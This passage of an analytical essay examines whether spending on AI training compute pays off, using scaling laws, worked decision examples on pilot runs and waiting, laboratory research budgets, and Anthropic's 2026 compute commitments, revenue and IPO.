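*GATE* (2025), Epoch AI's Growth and AI Transition Endogenous model, models the value of compute to the whole economy. In this simulation, the share of work tasks that AI can do rises in a straight line with the logarithm of training compute, from a starting threshold up to full automation. An imaginary planner divides the world's output between consumption, ordinary capital, chips and research to maximize the value of people's consumption over time. Under the model's automation assumption, returns to compute diminish a little more slowly than on the loss curve. On that part of the calculation alone, justifying ten times the compute would take ten times the value, instead of the 15 times implied by the loss curve.

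In GATE, the optimal investment in AI for 2025 is $25 trillion, roughly a fifth of the world's yearly output. Epoch AI compared this with commitments such as OpenAI's $500 billion Stargate project, a fiftieth of the amount, and concluded that the world could be underinvesting far more than previously thought.

The gap could equally mean that the model overvalues compute. It assumes that enough compute eventually automates every task, and a planner who expects that will pay almost anything to get there sooner. *GATE* also leaves out the supply of training data and competition between companies, and Epoch AI describes its main inputs, such as the compute needed for automation, as highly uncertain. A company would spend less than the planner because others copy its research, leaving it with only part of the benefit. The model has an optional setting that lowers the return on research to account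 for this. The $25 trillion therefore depends on assumptions about value that scaling laws cannot test.

### What a pilot run is worth

A forecast is worth money only if it can change a decision. Suppose a training run costs $1 billion and has a 30 percent chance of paying $3 billion, and otherwise pays nothing. The average payoff is $900 million, so the developer would lose $100 million on average and should not go ahead.

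Now suppose the developer can use a $20 million pilot to forecast whether the large run will succeed. The forecast is right 95 percent of the time, both when the large run would succeed and when it would fail. The developer pays for the large run only if the forecast is favourable.

| The large run would | Forecast | Probability | Profit if this happens | Contribution to the average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
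| Succeed | Favourable | 28.5% | $2 billion | +$570 million |
| Succeed | Unfavourable | 1.5% | 0 | 0 |
| Fail | Favourable | 3.5% | −$1 billion | −$35 million |
| Fail | Unfavourable | 66.5% | 0 | 0 |

The contributions add up to $535 million, so the developer's expected gain after paying for the pilot is $515 million. Most of that gain comes from the 66.5 percent of cases in which the pilot prevents a $1 billion loss.

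If the forecast is right with probability q, the expected gain in millions of dollars is

600q − 700(1 − q) − 20 = 1,300q − 720

Each percentage point of accuracy is therefore worth $13 million. If the results of small runs are so scattered that the forecast is right only 55 percent of the time, the pilot has an expected gain of −$5 million and is not worth buying. It breaks even at an accuracy of 720/1,300, or about 55.4 percent. The large run pays for itself on average only if its chance of success is above one third. That chance is 34 percent after a favourable forecast from the weak pilot, compared with 89 percent after one from the accurate pilot.

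The forecast has to predict the payoff, which is harder than predicting the loss. Suppose the loss forecast is right 95 percent of the time, and the steps from loss to benchmark score and from score to revenue are each right 80 percent of the time. If the errors are independent and two errors cancel out, the pilot is right about the payoff 66 percent of the time, and the expected gain falls from $515 million to about $141 million. Uslu and colleagues forecast loss with an error of 0.2 percent, but that accuracy would be worth much less to a developer who could not forecast sales.

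Repeating a weak pilot makes its forecast more reliable only if the pilots' errors are at least partly independent. If 25 pilots are each right 55 percent of the time and err independently, the majority is right about 69 percent of the time, which is worth about $200 million before subtracting the cost of the pilots. At $20 million each, they would cost $500 million. Stopping unpromising runs early, with the largest saving that Schram and colleagues reported, would cut that to $6.5 million, provided the shortened runs were just as informative. Repetition would not help if the loss curve bends somewhere beyond the pilots, because all 25 would then be wrong together.

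### The value of waiting

A developer can also put off the decision. Pindyck (1990) points out in *Irreversibility, Uncertainty, and Investment* that a firm usually cannot recover the money it invests but can often delay investing to wait for new information. *The Value of Waiting to Invest* (1982) shows that, under those conditions, the rule of investing whenever benefits exceed costs is wrong because it ignores the value of keeping the choice open. Dixit and Pindyck's textbook, *Investment under Uncertainty*, develops this idea into a general theory.

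In a set of slides, Zhao, an economist at Iowa State University, gives the example of a project that costs $84 and is expected to earn $10 a year forever, which is worth $100 today at 10 percent interest. Investing now gains $16 on average. But in a year's time the investor will learn whether the project earns $15 a year or only $5, with equal chances. The investor will drop the project if it earns $5, and will gain $66 if it earns $15, because it is then worth $150. The average gain from waiting, discounted by a year, is $30, so it is better to wait even though the project already looks profitable. With these numbers, investing at once is best only if the project costs less than about $58, so its expected value has to be at least 1.7 times its cost.

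Waiting helps here because new information arrives whether or not anyone invests. In AI, this is only partly true. A company behind the leaders can learn which ideas work from publications, rumours and the behaviour of rival models, and skip many of the experiments. The leading company can find out whether the curve continues only by training a larger model.

GATE has an option in which the planner is uncertain how compute relates to automation and assigns probabilities to several possible curves. The curves coincide up to a point, beyond which all but one flatten out before full automation. The planner can rule out a flattening curve only after training a model large enough to pass the point where that curve would have flattened. This uncertainty lowers or delays investment, partly because the planner is averse to risk.

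One weakness of the model is that the true curve always reaches full automation, so every plateau the planner worries about is a false alarm. The simulation can therefore show how much a cautious planner loses by investing too slowly, but not how much a confident one loses by building for a curve that flattens.

### Scattered results and willingness to invest

Spending more can be justified even if results are scattered or sometimes get worse with scale, contrary to the strong form of the claim about predictability. The pilot example shows part of the reason. If the billion-dollar run's chance of success were 40 percent instead of 30, it would gain $200 million on average with no forecast at all, and a risk-neutral investor, who cares only about the average, would fund it. The 55 percent pilot would then be a waste of money, because even after an unfavourable forecast the chance of success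 would be 35 percent, still above the one third needed to break even.

In this example, a perfect forecast would raise the average gain from $200 million to $800 million, because the developer would never pay for a failure. Unpredictability therefore costs the developer $600 million on average, but the project is still worth funding. Unpredictability stops investment only when the average return without a forecast is low, as it was at 30 percent.

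Returns are harder to predict in some other industries. Most drug candidates that enter human trials never reach the market, and most start-ups that venture capitalists fund return little, so investors in both fields spread their money over many projects. A $1 billion project with a 10 percent chance of paying $15 billion has an average return of 50 percent, but it loses everything nine times out of ten. Splitting the same money among 20 independent projects, each costing $50 million with a 10 percent chance of paying $750 million, keeps the average return the same and lowers the chance of losing everything to 12 percent. The chance of an overall loss is still 39 percent, but it falls to 12 percent with 100 such projects.

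They also spend in stages. A drug company tests a compound on a few dozen people before it pays for a trial with thousands, and a venture fund gives a start-up enough money to reach its next milestone. A laboratory whose smallest runs give results too scattered to be useful can do the same by running a larger test. If a $100 million run forecasts the billion-dollar run correctly 90 percent of the time, the formula above, with the higher price in place of the $20 million, gives an expected gain of $370 million. Adding the 55 percent pilot before that test would lower the gain to about $200 million, because the laboratory would abandon nearly half of the runs that would have succeeded. Scatter at small scale makes a useful forecast more expensive, but in the original example a laboratory could pay up to $600 million for a perfect test before its expected gain fell to zero.

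### How much compute goes to experiments

Laboratories already spend most of their research compute on work whose results are hard to forecast. Epoch AI estimated how OpenAI used its compute in 2024 from investor documents seen by journalists. The documents listed $3 billion for training, $1.8 billion for inference, and $1 billion for research, with the research bill spread over several years. Epoch AI assumed two years, which brings research to $2 billion and total research and development to $5 billion. It then estimated the cost of the final training runs for released models such as GPT-4o and GPT-4.5.

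Denain and Wu repeated the exercise for MiniMax and Z.ai, two Chinese companies that disclosed their compute spending when they went public in January 2026.

| Company | Period | Research and development compute | Share for final training runs |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | 2024 | $5 billion | 9.6% |
| MiniMax | October 2024 to September 2025 | $141 million | 22.6% |
| Z.ai | July 2024 to June 2025 | $216 million | 12.3% |

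The rest went to experiments at various scales, synthetic data, basic research and models that the companies never released. These shares are rough. For GPT-4.5, Epoch AI's low estimates of the number of chips, the length of the run and the hourly price multiply to about $130 million, and its high estimates to about $1.2 billion. The OpenAI documents also included projections for the last quarter of the year. For MiniMax, a single video model accounts for about 40 percent of the final-run total, and leaving out its whole model family lowers the final-run share to about 12 percent. The general pattern is more reliable than the exact numbers. OpenAI's final runs would take 12 percent of its research bill if the bill covered one year instead of two, and 8 percent if it covered three. These are shares of dollars, and experiments use chips less efficiently than final runs do, so final runs probably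 account for a larger share of FLOP.

Forecasting alone could justify only a small part of the nine dollars spent on other work for every dollar of final training. In the pilot example, even a perfect forecast was worth only 60 cents for each dollar of the large run. Most of the money must go to something else, chiefly better training recipes, which lower the whole curve, while a larger run only moves along it.

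A simple model shows how a laboratory might divide its money between experiments and the final training run. Suppose it spends X on experiments and F on the final run, and experiments make each FLOP of the final run more productive in proportion to X^e. The loss then depends on X^e × F, and for a fixed total the best split has X/F equal to e. A ratio of nine to one would mean that doubling the spending on experiments made the recipe more than 500 times as efficient, which is far too large to be plausible. The experiments must therefore have benefits beyond the next model. A better recipe can also improve later models and lower the cost of serving customers, and in GATE better software raises the useful output of the entire stock of chips. GPT-5 is consistent with this explanation. According to Epoch AI, its final run used less compute than GPT-4.5's, while OpenAI's spending on research and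 development compute grew from about $5 billion in 2024 to a projected $9 billion in 2025.

Denain and Wu wondered whether companies behind the leaders need fewer experiments. If these companies can learn from the leaders what works, they should put a larger share of their compute into final runs. MiniMax's share fits that idea and Z.ai's doesn't, but three companies are too few to settle the question.

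In 2024, then, OpenAI could use a scaling law to forecast the return on roughly a tenth of its research compute. It seems to have spent the rest much as other risky industries spend money, spreading it across many projects and committing it in stages. OpenAI says its researchers test improvements at scale and build the successful ones into a core training run. This is good evidence that widely varying results do not stop a well-funded laboratory from investing.

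The predictable tenth still matters, because much of the value of the other nine tenths depends on scaling being predictable. An experiment on a small model is useful because a recipe that does better at small scale usually does better at large scale too. If scaling were erratic, a laboratory could not tell which of its successful experiments to build into the large run.

### Large bets that cannot be split

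Spreading money across many bets, or committing it in stages, protects an investor only if the bets are small, separate and easy to abandon. A frontier training run and its data centre can be none of these, and unpredictable returns then cost the investor much more.

An investor's wealth matters because few investors are risk-neutral. In a standard model of risk aversion, investors care about proportional changes in wealth, so losing half is as bad as doubling is good. Such an investor should accept the billion-dollar run with a 40 percent chance of success only if their total wealth is about $5 billion or more. For an investor with $1.2 billion, the average gain is still $200 million, but 60 percent of the time they are left with $200 million, too little to try again. A more reliable forecast would be worth most to the smaller investor, who has no other protection.

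Debt makes this worse, since a lender doesn't share in a great success. Suppose a lender puts up the whole $1 billion and gets nothing back if the run fails. With the original 30 percent chance of success, the lender must be promised about $3.3 billion to break even, ignoring ordinary interest, which is more than the run earns even if it succeeds. After a favourable forecast from the 95 percent pilot, the promised repayment falls to $1.12 billion, which looks like a risky but recognisable loan. After a favourable forecast from the 55 percent pilot, it is $2.9 billion, almost everything the run could earn. Borrowing is hard to avoid at the current scale. Epoch AI's *Will financing bottleneck AI compute?* (2026) reports that the largest laboratories' planned data centres cost far more than the laboratories' profits and possibly more than they can raise themselves.

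A good forecast can lose all its value if it comes too late. The Indian Express' *What Anthropic’s IPO filing reveals about its soaring revenues* reports that Anthropic has to book much of its computing capacity years before it knows how much its customers will use. In the original example, the chance of success was 30 percent and the pilot was 95 percent accurate. If the developer has to order $800 million of non-refundable capacity before the same pilot is ready, an unfavourable forecast saves only the remaining $200 million. The expected gain of $515 million becomes an expected loss of $29 million.

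A developer can recover part of this by using the capacity for something else. Tom's Hardware's *Anthropic’s IPO filing shows most of its compute goes to R&D* quotes the company as saying that all its work shares a single pool of compute, so chips it doesn't need for training can serve customers. If the developer in the example could get back half of the $800 million whenever it cancelled the run, the expected loss would become an expected gain of $243 million. The amount it recovered would depend on why it cancelled. A bug in one recipe would leave the chips as valuable as before, but if returns had flattened for everyone, other laboratories would be trying to get rid of their chips at the same time, and the developer would probably recover much less than half.

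## How laboratories and investors have used the curves

In January 2020, Kaplan and colleagues at OpenAI published a scaling law for language models, fitted to models of up to about 1.5 billion parameters. By May, the company had acted on it by training GPT-3, which has 175 billion. Tom Brown and colleagues introduced GPT-3 in *Language Models are Few-Shot Learners*, where they justified the jump in size by pointing out that loss falls smoothly with scale and tends to track performance on language tasks. They presented the model as a test of whether the trend would continue. Kaplan and several of his co-authors worked on both papers.

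GPT-3 took about 3,600 petaflop-days to train, about 250 times as much compute as the largest models in the earlier study. Brown and colleagues reported that the power law held over another two orders of magnitude of compute with only a small deviation. Many skills improved as the loss fell, though a few stayed at chance. Revenue was not part of the test because OpenAI did not yet sell access to a language model.

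OpenAI wanted predictable results from GPT-4 because, as it explained in its 2023 report on the model, tuning a run of that size by trial and error is not feasible. Investors were hearing a looser version of the same idea. TechCrunch reported in April 2023 that Anthropic, a rival founded by former OpenAI staff, planned to spend about $1 billion over 18 months on a model ten times as capable as the strongest then available. Anthropic also told investors that whoever trained the best models of 2025 and 2026 would be too far ahead for others to catch.

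A scaling law supports neither claim. It predicts loss, which does not measure how many times more capable one model is than another. Under Kaplan and colleagues' law, ten times the compute lowers the loss by about 11 percent. The prediction about rivals was a guess about competition, and xAI, founded the same year, had a model near the frontier by 2025.

### Altman's argument for ever larger spending

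Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, set out the investment case in his essay *Three Observations* (2025). He wrote that a model's intelligence roughly equals the logarithm of the resources used to train and run it, chiefly training compute, data and inference compute. He added that a developer can apparently spend any amount and get "continuous and predictable gains", and that the cost of using a given level of AI falls about tenfold every year. He also claimed that the value to society of a steady rise in intelligence is "super-exponential", so he saw no reason for exponentially growing investment to stop soon.

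The claim about the logarithm goes further than the scaling laws support. Under the refitted Chinchilla formula, successive tenfold increases in compute lower the loss by 0.12, 0.08, 0.05 and 0.03, whereas a logarithm would lower it by the same amount each time. A logarithm fits some averages of benchmark scores better than it fits loss. "Arbitrary amounts of money" also goes beyond anything tested, since the longest forecast of loss described in the earlier sections covered a factor of about 10,000 in compute and extended only as far as GPT-4.

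Even if the logarithmic relationship is right, each equal step in intelligence costs ten times as much as the last, so the case for investing depends on the claim about value. The table uses invented numbers to compare two possibilities. In one, value triples with every step. In the other, it triples at the first step, rises ninefold at the second and 27-fold at the third, which is the kind of growth Altman has in mind.

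| Step in intelligence | Cost | Value if it triples each time | Value if its growth accelerates |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 5 | 5 |
| 2 | 10 | 15 | 15 |
| 3 | 100 | 45 | 135 |
| 4 | 1,000 | 135 | 3,645 |

Value that triples at each step grows exponentially, yet the third step loses money and the fourth loses far more. Both steps would be excellent investments if value grew faster than exponentially. The figures for the first two steps are the same in both cases, and an investor cannot use a scaling law to tell them apart. Altman gives no measurements of value in the essay.

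Altman's claim about falling prices makes the seller's problem harder. He cites the price per token, which fell about 150-fold between GPT-4 in early 2023 and GPT-4o in mid-2024. If the price of a given ability falls 90% in a year, customers must use it ten times as much for revenue to stay level. Altman expects lower prices to bring much more use, and so far they have. But he also compares AI to the transistor, whose gains spread so widely that people hardly think about transistor companies. If the comparison holds, society could gain enormously from a training run that never repays the company that funded it.

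### Larger runs that disappointed

In November 2024, three news organisations reported within a week that the returns on larger models were shrinking. The Information wrote that Orion, OpenAI's next large model, had improved on GPT-4 by less than GPT-4 had improved on GPT-3, and that some employees found it no more reliable at tasks such as coding. Bloomberg reported similar disappointment at Google and Anthropic. Ilya Sutskever, an OpenAI co-founder who had left to start Safe Superintelligence, told Reuters that the results of scaling up pretraining had plateaued. Altman replied on social media that "there is no wall".

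These reports all described what models could do, or how that compared with expectations, and none plotted loss against compute. They are equally consistent with a loss curve that bent away from the forecast and with one that followed it while the models' skills fell short of expectations.

OpenAI released Orion as GPT-4.5 in February 2025. Altman called it a giant, expensive model and warned that it would not beat every rival on benchmarks. In its announcement, OpenAI compared GPT-4.5 with GPT-4o, its standard model, and o3-mini, a small model it had trained to reason at length.

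| Test | GPT-4o | GPT-4.5 | o3-mini |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPQA (science questions) | 53.6% | 71.4% | 79.7% |
| AIME 2024 (competition mathematics) | 9.3% | 36.7% | 87.3% |
| SWE-bench Verified (fixing software) | 30.7% | 38.0% | 61.0% |
| SWE-Lancer (paid freelance coding jobs) | 23.3% | 32.6% | 10.8% |

GPT-4.5 was clearly better than GPT-4o on every test in the table, but on three of them it scored lower than a reasoning model that OpenAI sold for $4.40 per million output tokens, against $150 for GPT-4.5. The reasoning model writes many more tokens per answer, so the difference in cost per answer is smaller. OpenAI announced in April that it would withdraw GPT-4.5 from its service for software developers. GPT-4.5 fell short as a product mainly because reinforcement learning had made it cheaper to reach the same scores.

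The limited evidence on the loss suggests that the curve held. In a discussion of the training run, which OpenAI posted that April, the researcher Daniel Selsam called predictable loss a defining feature of the GPT series and said that the lower loss had again brought subtle abilities that nobody had planned. His colleague Alex Paino said that in some respects data had begun to limit progress more than compute, which is how a shortage of text would start to bend the curve. Both were employees describing their own work, and OpenAI has not published a loss curve for the model.

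Meta's Behemoth is harder to interpret. Meta announced it in April 2025 as a model with about two trillion parameters that was still in training but had already served as a teacher for two smaller Llama 4 models. Meta claimed that it beat GPT-4.5 on several science and mathematics tests. In May, The Wall Street Journal reported that Meta had delayed the release because engineers were struggling to improve the model enough. In July, The New York Times reported that Meta's new AI leadership had discussed abandoning the model, which Meta never released.

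SemiAnalysis, a firm that studies the chip industry, blamed the design of Behemoth's attention mechanism, the quality of its data, and a change partway through training in how it sent tokens to different parts of the network. If that is right, Behemoth landed above the line because it was badly trained, like the poorly tuned pilots in earlier sections, and its result is weak evidence of where the line goes. But SemiAnalysis relied on unnamed sources, and without Meta's pilot runs, outsiders cannot tell whether Behemoth missed its forecast or whether Meta had made one.

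Epoch AI estimates that GPT-5, which OpenAI released in August 2025, took less training compute than GPT-4.5. Epoch AI attributes this to reinforcement learning still taking little compute to scale up, rather than to OpenAI giving up on scale. Learning to scale it up well took experiments, which run faster on a smaller model. With competitors releasing reasoning models every few months, OpenAI did better to apply the new methods to a medium-sized model than to wait until it could apply them to one as large as GPT-4.5. A smaller model was also cheaper to run for OpenAI's hundreds of millions of users.

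Epoch AI expected the decline in total compute to be temporary because, as Ord also argued, the cheap gains from reinforcement learning run out and a laboratory then has to increase total compute again. On this account, OpenAI shifted its spending to where the next dollar would bring the largest gain, and its choice is not evidence that pretraining had stopped working.

### Ordering compute before the revenue arrives

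A company that accepts Altman's argument still has to decide how many chips to order. EconoTimes' *Anthropic’s $900.9 Billion Compute Commitments Stretch to 2045* (2026) recounts how Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, described this decision at the DealBook Summit in December 2025. Anthropic has to order capacity years ahead. If it orders too little, customers go to competitors, and if it orders too much, it cannot pay. He said the company therefore plans around a low-growth scenario, near the 10th percentile, so that it could still meet its obligations if demand disappointed.

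In a February 2026 interview with Dwarkesh Patel, Amodei put figures on the danger of buying too much compute. Anthropic's revenue had been growing about tenfold a year. A company that expected this to continue might order $1 trillion of compute for a year in which it forecast $1 trillion of revenue. If only $800 billion came in, the company would go bankrupt, and no hedge could save it. Amodei was much more confident about what the technology would be able to do than about when customers would pay for it. Buying compute a year too early could ruin the company even if he was right about the technology and the eventual revenue.

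The faster a company expects its revenue to grow, the more a delay in that growth costs. Suppose a company has revenue of $10 billion, expects $100 billion next year, and orders compute costing 60 percent of the expected revenue. If the growth comes a year late, it owes $60 billion with $10 billion coming in. A company that expected only threefold growth would owe $18 billion, and could probably borrow the missing $8 billion.

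Operations researchers have a standard formula for this kind of order, originally for shops that must buy stock before they know the demand. If each dollar of compute brings in r dollars when customers use it and nothing when they don't, the order with the highest average profit covers demand up to this percentile:

1 − 1/r

Tom's Hardware reports that Anthropic earned $2.08 for each dollar of compute in the second quarter of 2026, up from $0.40 in early 2025. At $2.08, the formula gives the 52nd percentile. Each dollar spent on compute that serves customers brought in almost seven dollars, which gives the 85th. Planning around the 10th percentile is far more cautious than either. The formula treats a dollar lost and a dollar forgone as equally bad, so this caution makes sense only for a company that considers bankruptcy much worse than missed sales.

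Ordering too little compute can also be expensive. *Anthropic swings to $567m Q3 operating loss on $5bn of short-term compute* (Rijo, 2026) reports that Anthropic went from an operating profit of $974 million in the second quarter of 2026 to a loss of $567 million in the third. Anthropic attributed this mainly to $5.0 billion of compute on short-term contracts, which costs much more than capacity reserved years ahead, and to $2.0 billion of non-cash charges for matching donations. Ordering too little cost Anthropic only the difference in price, which is less than $5.0 billion, because it would have paid for most of that compute under a long-term contract too.

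### What Anthropic has promised to pay

These figures are public because Anthropic decided to sell shares, and American law requires a prospectus before a public offering. Anthropic filed its prospectus, *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026), with the regulator on 26 October. Tom's Hardware went through Anthropic's compute contracts one by one.

| Supplier | Amount | Term | Can Anthropic leave? |
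|---|---|---|---|
| Broadcom | about $161.2 billion | five-year leases, some from 2026 | only if Broadcom defaults |
| Google | at least $114.5 billion | to 2033 | only after a serious breach by Google |
| Google and others, later chips | $125–150 billion (estimate) | delivery 2028–2031 | not stated |
| SpaceXAI | up to $120.5 billion | into 2029 | on 90 days' notice, from early 2027 |
| Amazon | at least $110 billion | to 2036 | only after a serious breach by Amazon |
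| Microsoft | at least $44.9 billion | to 2033 | for breach or undelivered capacity |
| Nscale | up to $44.6 billion | into 2033 | in limited cases |
| Lambda | about $41.3 billion | into 2034 | partly |
| AMD | more than $20 billion expected | from 2027 | only after a serious breach by AMD |

The rows add up to between $782 billion and $807 billion, but they mix minimums, maximums and estimates, which is why newspapers gave different totals for the same company. Mint reported more than $475 billion for computing capacity and more than $750 billion with chip leases. IBTimes UK's *Anthropic's IPO Filing Reveals AI Computing Commitments Through 2045* (2026) compares MarketWatch's figure of up to $807 billion with the $518 billion Reuters took from an earlier confidential draft, and warns that the two figures use different definitions.

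Anthropic left its own total blank in October, then reported it on 2 November as $895.4 billion, nearly all for compute and infrastructure. According to National Law Review's *Anthropic's S-1* (2026), this excludes another $150 billion to $175 billion that Anthropic expects to pay under arrangements with no fixed amount. A further amendment on 10 November raised the total to $900.9 billion. EconoTimes reports that $70.7 billion is due in the twelve months after September, $451.6 billion before the end of 2030, and almost all of the rest between 2031 and 2045.

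Anthropic's revenue in the third quarter was $16.96 billion, an annual rate of about $68 billion. The payments due in the next twelve months are slightly larger. If the $451.6 billion includes those payments, Anthropic will owe an average of about $117 billion a year from late 2027 to the end of 2030. To keep earning $2.08 for each dollar of compute, it would then need revenue of about $240 billion a year, three and a half times the current rate.

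That ratio has already fallen. Mint's *Anthropic made $33 billion in 9 months* (2026) reports that nine-month compute expenses grew by $14.4 billion, or 329 percent, which implies a total of about $18.8 billion. Subtracting the first half leaves about $9.8 billion for the third quarter, so each dollar of compute brought in about $1.70. The expensive short-term contracts explain at least part of the drop.

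UA.News' *Anthropic commits to spend up to $567 billion on computing capacity* (2026) reports that Anthropic describes access to specialised computing as critical to developing, training, improving and deploying its models. That description does not indicate how much better a model another $10 billion would buy. In November, Anthropic also added a warning, quoted by Rijo, that it may "imminently" meet its own definition of dramatically accelerated progress due to AI. If models speed up the research that improves models, the return on compute could rise above anything in the older curves. It would also be harder to forecast, because no one has fitted a curve to that process over a comparable range.

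Anthropic already spends most of its compute budget on training, research and internal use. Tom's Hardware estimates that these took at least $5.93 billion of the $8.95 billion the company spent on compute in the first half of 2026, while serving paying customers took $2.38 billion. If research stopped producing worthwhile returns, Anthropic could use those chips to serve customers only if there were enough demand.

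### Whether the revenue will cover the outlay

Anthropic's suppliers are also taking financial risks. After the first-quarter results, the Financial Times calculated that Alphabet, Amazon, Microsoft and Meta planned about $725 billion of capital spending in 2026, 77 percent more than in 2025. Amazon and Alphabet later raised their plans. Some of this money pays for warehouses and ordinary cloud computing, but AI data centres account for most of the growth.

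In 2024 David Cahn, a partner at the investment firm Sequoia Capital, suggested judging such sums by doubling what companies spend on AI data centres, because whoever rents the computing power needs a profit margin of about half. For $725 billion of spending, this means end customers would have to provide $1.45 trillion of revenue, more than twenty times what Anthropic now earns in a year. The revenue can arrive over the life of the equipment, so with chips that last five years it comes to $290 billion a year. But companies are likely to spend at least as much in 2027, which would add another $290 billion a year or more.

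The disagreement about these sums concerns both scaling and sales. Altman, Amodei and many investors and commentators expect the technical trend to hold. One of them, Zvi Mowshowitz, writes on his blog, thezvi, that Anthropic is already profitable for the purposes that matter and will need more compute than it has ordered. He points out that at the end of June the company held $131.7 billion in cash and short-term investments out of the $141.1 billion it had raised. So far it has paid for most of its growth out of revenue.

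Gary Marcus, a cognitive scientist and longtime critic of deep learning, doubts the trend itself. In *Deep Learning Is Hitting a Wall* (2022), he argued that scaling laws are observations like Moore's law, a long-running trend in chip-making that eventually slowed, and that predicting words well is not the same as understanding. The first point is correct, and researchers who fit the curves say much the same. The second has held up less well, because models have kept improving on tests of reasoning, although this took reinforcement learning as well as larger pretraining runs. Marcus has also said that Anthropic's revenue projections have no chance of coming true, and he could be right about that even if models keep improving.

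In a lecture in December 2024, Sutskever argued that pretraining as the field knew it would end, because compute keeps growing while there is only one internet to train on. A year later, he told Dwarkesh Patel that the years from 2020 to 2025 had been an age of scaling and that an age of research was returning, now with much larger computers. He said a hundredfold increase in compute would not transform everything, though he didn't claim that more compute would achieve nothing. He also said companies had liked scaling because it was a low-risk way to invest. A company that bought more data and compute knew it would get something, whereas one that paid researchers to look for new ideas might get nothing.

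Sutskever's explanation is consistent with the calculation in the previous section, where an accurate forecast was worth hundreds of millions of dollars to the developer of a single run. One objection is that laboratories have kept spending heavily since forecasting became harder, and his own company has raised billions of dollars for less predictable research.

Other critics accept the technical trend but doubt that enough revenue will follow. Stijn Van Nieuwerburgh, a finance professor at Columbia University, is one of them, and The Economist took a similar view in July 2026. Even if the loss curve never plateaus, prices could fall faster than use grows, or customers could decide that last year's model is good enough. The stopping rule in the previous section allows for this, because its value term can shrink while the curve stays the same.

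Anthropic's contracts show how exposed a laboratory is to that outcome. Kahn (2026) reports in *Anthropic's S-1 makes clear it's on the hook for billions in compute* that about 80 percent of the company's first-half revenue came from businesses that pay for what they use, and that many can cut back or leave with little or no notice. At the end of June, customers had committed by contract to about $10.8 billion of future spending. Anthropic's own minimum purchase commitments on the same date were $265.6 billion, according to Tom's Hardware. Anthropic has since been moving large customers to multi-year contracts that offer lower prices in exchange for fixed minimums.

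Anthropic's quarterly revenue grew by 144 percent in the second quarter of 2026 and by 47 percent in the third. *Anthropic's financials are surprisingly strong* (Understanding AI, 2026) calls the reason for that slowdown the biggest open question about the company's finances. If growth stayed at 47 percent a quarter for another year, annual revenue would reach about $315 billion, well over the $240 billion calculated above. If the growth rate halved each quarter instead, revenue would level off near $105 billion a year, less than the compute payments alone. The third-quarter figures are consistent with either path. Anthropic was also short of computing capacity for much of the year, so some of the slowdown may reflect customers it could not serve.

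Outside investors have little technical evidence for judging spending on training compute. Laboratories treat their loss curves as trade secrets, and even the published GPT-4 plot gave compute only as a fraction of GPT-4's own. Investors can see benchmark scores, prices and sales. Anthropic, for example, reported that more than 1,900 customers had each brought in over $1 million in the past year, and that existing customers were spending about nine times as much as a year earlier. Sales depend on the model's quality, but also on rivals, prices and how fast companies change their habits. If loss stopped following the predicted curve, the laboratory would know within weeks, while shareholders might find out only when a later model sold badly.

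The shares began trading on 19 November. The Tech Portal's *Anthropic opens at $111.50, breaching $2Tn valuation, but has pared gains since* (2026) reports that Anthropic sold about 980 million of them at $83 each, above its planned price range. Together with a private placement to suppliers, including Nvidia and Alphabet, this raised $107.3 billion, though some of that may have gone to existing holders, whom the prospectus also allowed to sell. The offer price valued Anthropic at about $1.5 trillion, counting all the shares it may have to issue, or 22 times its annualised third-quarter revenue. The shares closed their first day at just over $97 (Stan, 2026, *Anthropic shares close 17% above IPO price*).

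Buyers at that price are paying for growth that hasn't happened yet. Gavin Ezekowitz, an investment manager quoted in *Anthropic makes historic $2T debut on Wall Street* (Moran, 2026), thinks the recent fall in the shares of chip and infrastructure companies may mean that the market is moving on from "compute at any cost" and will now judge companies by what the compute produces. Analysts' early estimates of the value of Anthropic's shares range from Morningstar's $92 today to Melius Research's two-year target of $155.
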